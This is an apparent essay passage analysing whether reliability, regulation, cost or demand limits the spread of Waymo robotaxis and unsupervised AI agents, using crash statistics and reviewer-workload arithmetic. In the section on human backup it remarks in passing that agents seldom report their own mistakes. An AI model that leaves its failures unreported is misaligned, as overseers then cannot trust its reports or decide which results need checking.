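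Waymo produced that analysis itself, so an independent study is useful. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That rate implies about 64 Waymo crashes, which gives an interval of roughly 60–76% for the reduction. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

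The size of the reduction depends on the human baseline. An average for all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, but a regulator might reasonably want robotaxis to match a sober, attentive driver. If such drivers had 30% fewer crashes than the average, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to 74%, and the independent study's 68% would fall to 55%. The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on the streets they use is therefore strong.

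The evidence is much weaker for deaths, which Waymo's table combines with serious injuries. If none of the three most serious crashes was fatal, the upper limit for Waymo's death rate, by the rule of three, is 1.1 per 100 million miles. If each killed one person, the observed rate would also be 1.1. The national average is 1.09, so the published figures are consistent both with no deaths and with no improvement on human drivers. The large drop in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, though software can fail in ways that people rarely do, as when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

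The national average is also an imperfect comparison because it includes rural roads, where death rates are higher. If the human rate on Waymo's streets were 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance would be about 430 million miles. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. Their record therefore can't show how safe they would be elsewhere, and California's freeway ban in November illustrates how a good average can mask a specific weakness. The miles also come from many versions of the software, some of which Waymo no longer uses.

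The required reliability rises as a fleet grows. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor. At the average human death rate, a fleet driving 3.9 million miles a week would have one death about every 24 weeks. A fleet ten times as large would have one about every 12 weeks, even if it were 80% safer per mile. Voters and regulators may react more to the number of deaths than to the rate.

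### Human backup

An unreliable system can be part of a reliable product if people catch its mistakes. If an agent writes correct code 80% of the time and a reviewer catches 95% of its failures, only 1% of the work contains an unnoticed error. A company can therefore offer 99% reliability long before the agent reaches it alone.

The reviewer's time then limits growth. If checking a task takes a fifth as long as doing it, and the reviewer redoes the 19% of tasks in which they catch a failure, each task takes an average of 0.2 + 0.19 = 0.39 of the original human time. One person can then do about 2.6 times as much work as before. Raising the agent's success rate to 99% increases this to 4.8 times, and a perfect agent would increase it only to five times if someone still checked everything. To go further, the company has to leave some of the work unchecked, which requires knowing which results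 to trust. Agents give little help with this, since they seldom report their own mistakes.

For driverless taxis, the limit depends on what the human does. Putting a safety monitor in every car removes most of the labour savings, and the company has to hire someone for each car it adds. Remote assistance is much cheaper. Waymo's cars in California received help about four times per hundred rides. If the rate is the same everywhere, 500,000 rides a week would produce 20,000 requests. At an assumed two minutes each, four people on duty at all times could handle them, so the average workload would not stop the fleet from growing many times larger.

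Requests that arrive together are harder to manage. If a power cut disabled a city's traffic lights and 500 cars asked for help at once, those four people would need over four hours to answer them all. Waymo must therefore either pay staff who are idle most of the time or enable its cars to handle such events alone. The average number of requests per ride doesn't reflect the expense of either option.

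### Reliability compared with regulation, cost and demand

Austin provides a fairly clean comparison because Waymo and Tesla worked there under the same loose Texas rules. When Tesla opened its service in June 2025 with safety monitors on board, Waymo was already carrying passengers in the city with nobody at the wheel. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Tesla did not yet trust its software. Regulation can't explain it, and neither can cost, since the monitors made Tesla's rides more expensive to provide. Weak demand would not have been a reason to employ them either.

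Reliability explains less about Waymo's growth since then. Its cars already had a strong injury record after 56.7 million miles, yet the fleet still has fewer than 5,000 vehicles. The experts McKinsey surveyed ranked cost as a bigger problem than technology. Demand may matter too, given Hubbard's figures on empty miles. On city streets, reliability seems to have determined when driverless service could begin, but how fast it spreads now depends on cost and perhaps demand. Reliability is still the obstacle on freeways, where a regulator issued the ban in response to incidents on the road.

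In other cases, rules caused delays that better technology would not have prevented. Examples are Medicare's rule about the final read of a scan and China's late approval of Level 3 cars.

For agents in AI research, reliability is the best of the four explanations. OpenAI needs no permit to let an agent work unsupervised on its code, and it has plenty of demand for agents. Cost isn't stopping it either, since Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day. Researchers still step in because agents often fail when left alone. In ordinary businesses the causes are more mixed, since Gartner expects cost and unclear value to end projects too.

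If reliability is the main limit, unsupervised use should spread first to work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Coding agents, whose output a program can test, did become popular before general office assistants. However, developers can also train models more easily on work that a program can check, so coding agents may have spread first because they were better at their work. A clearer test would compare two kinds of work in which agents succeed equally often but mistakes in one do much more harm.
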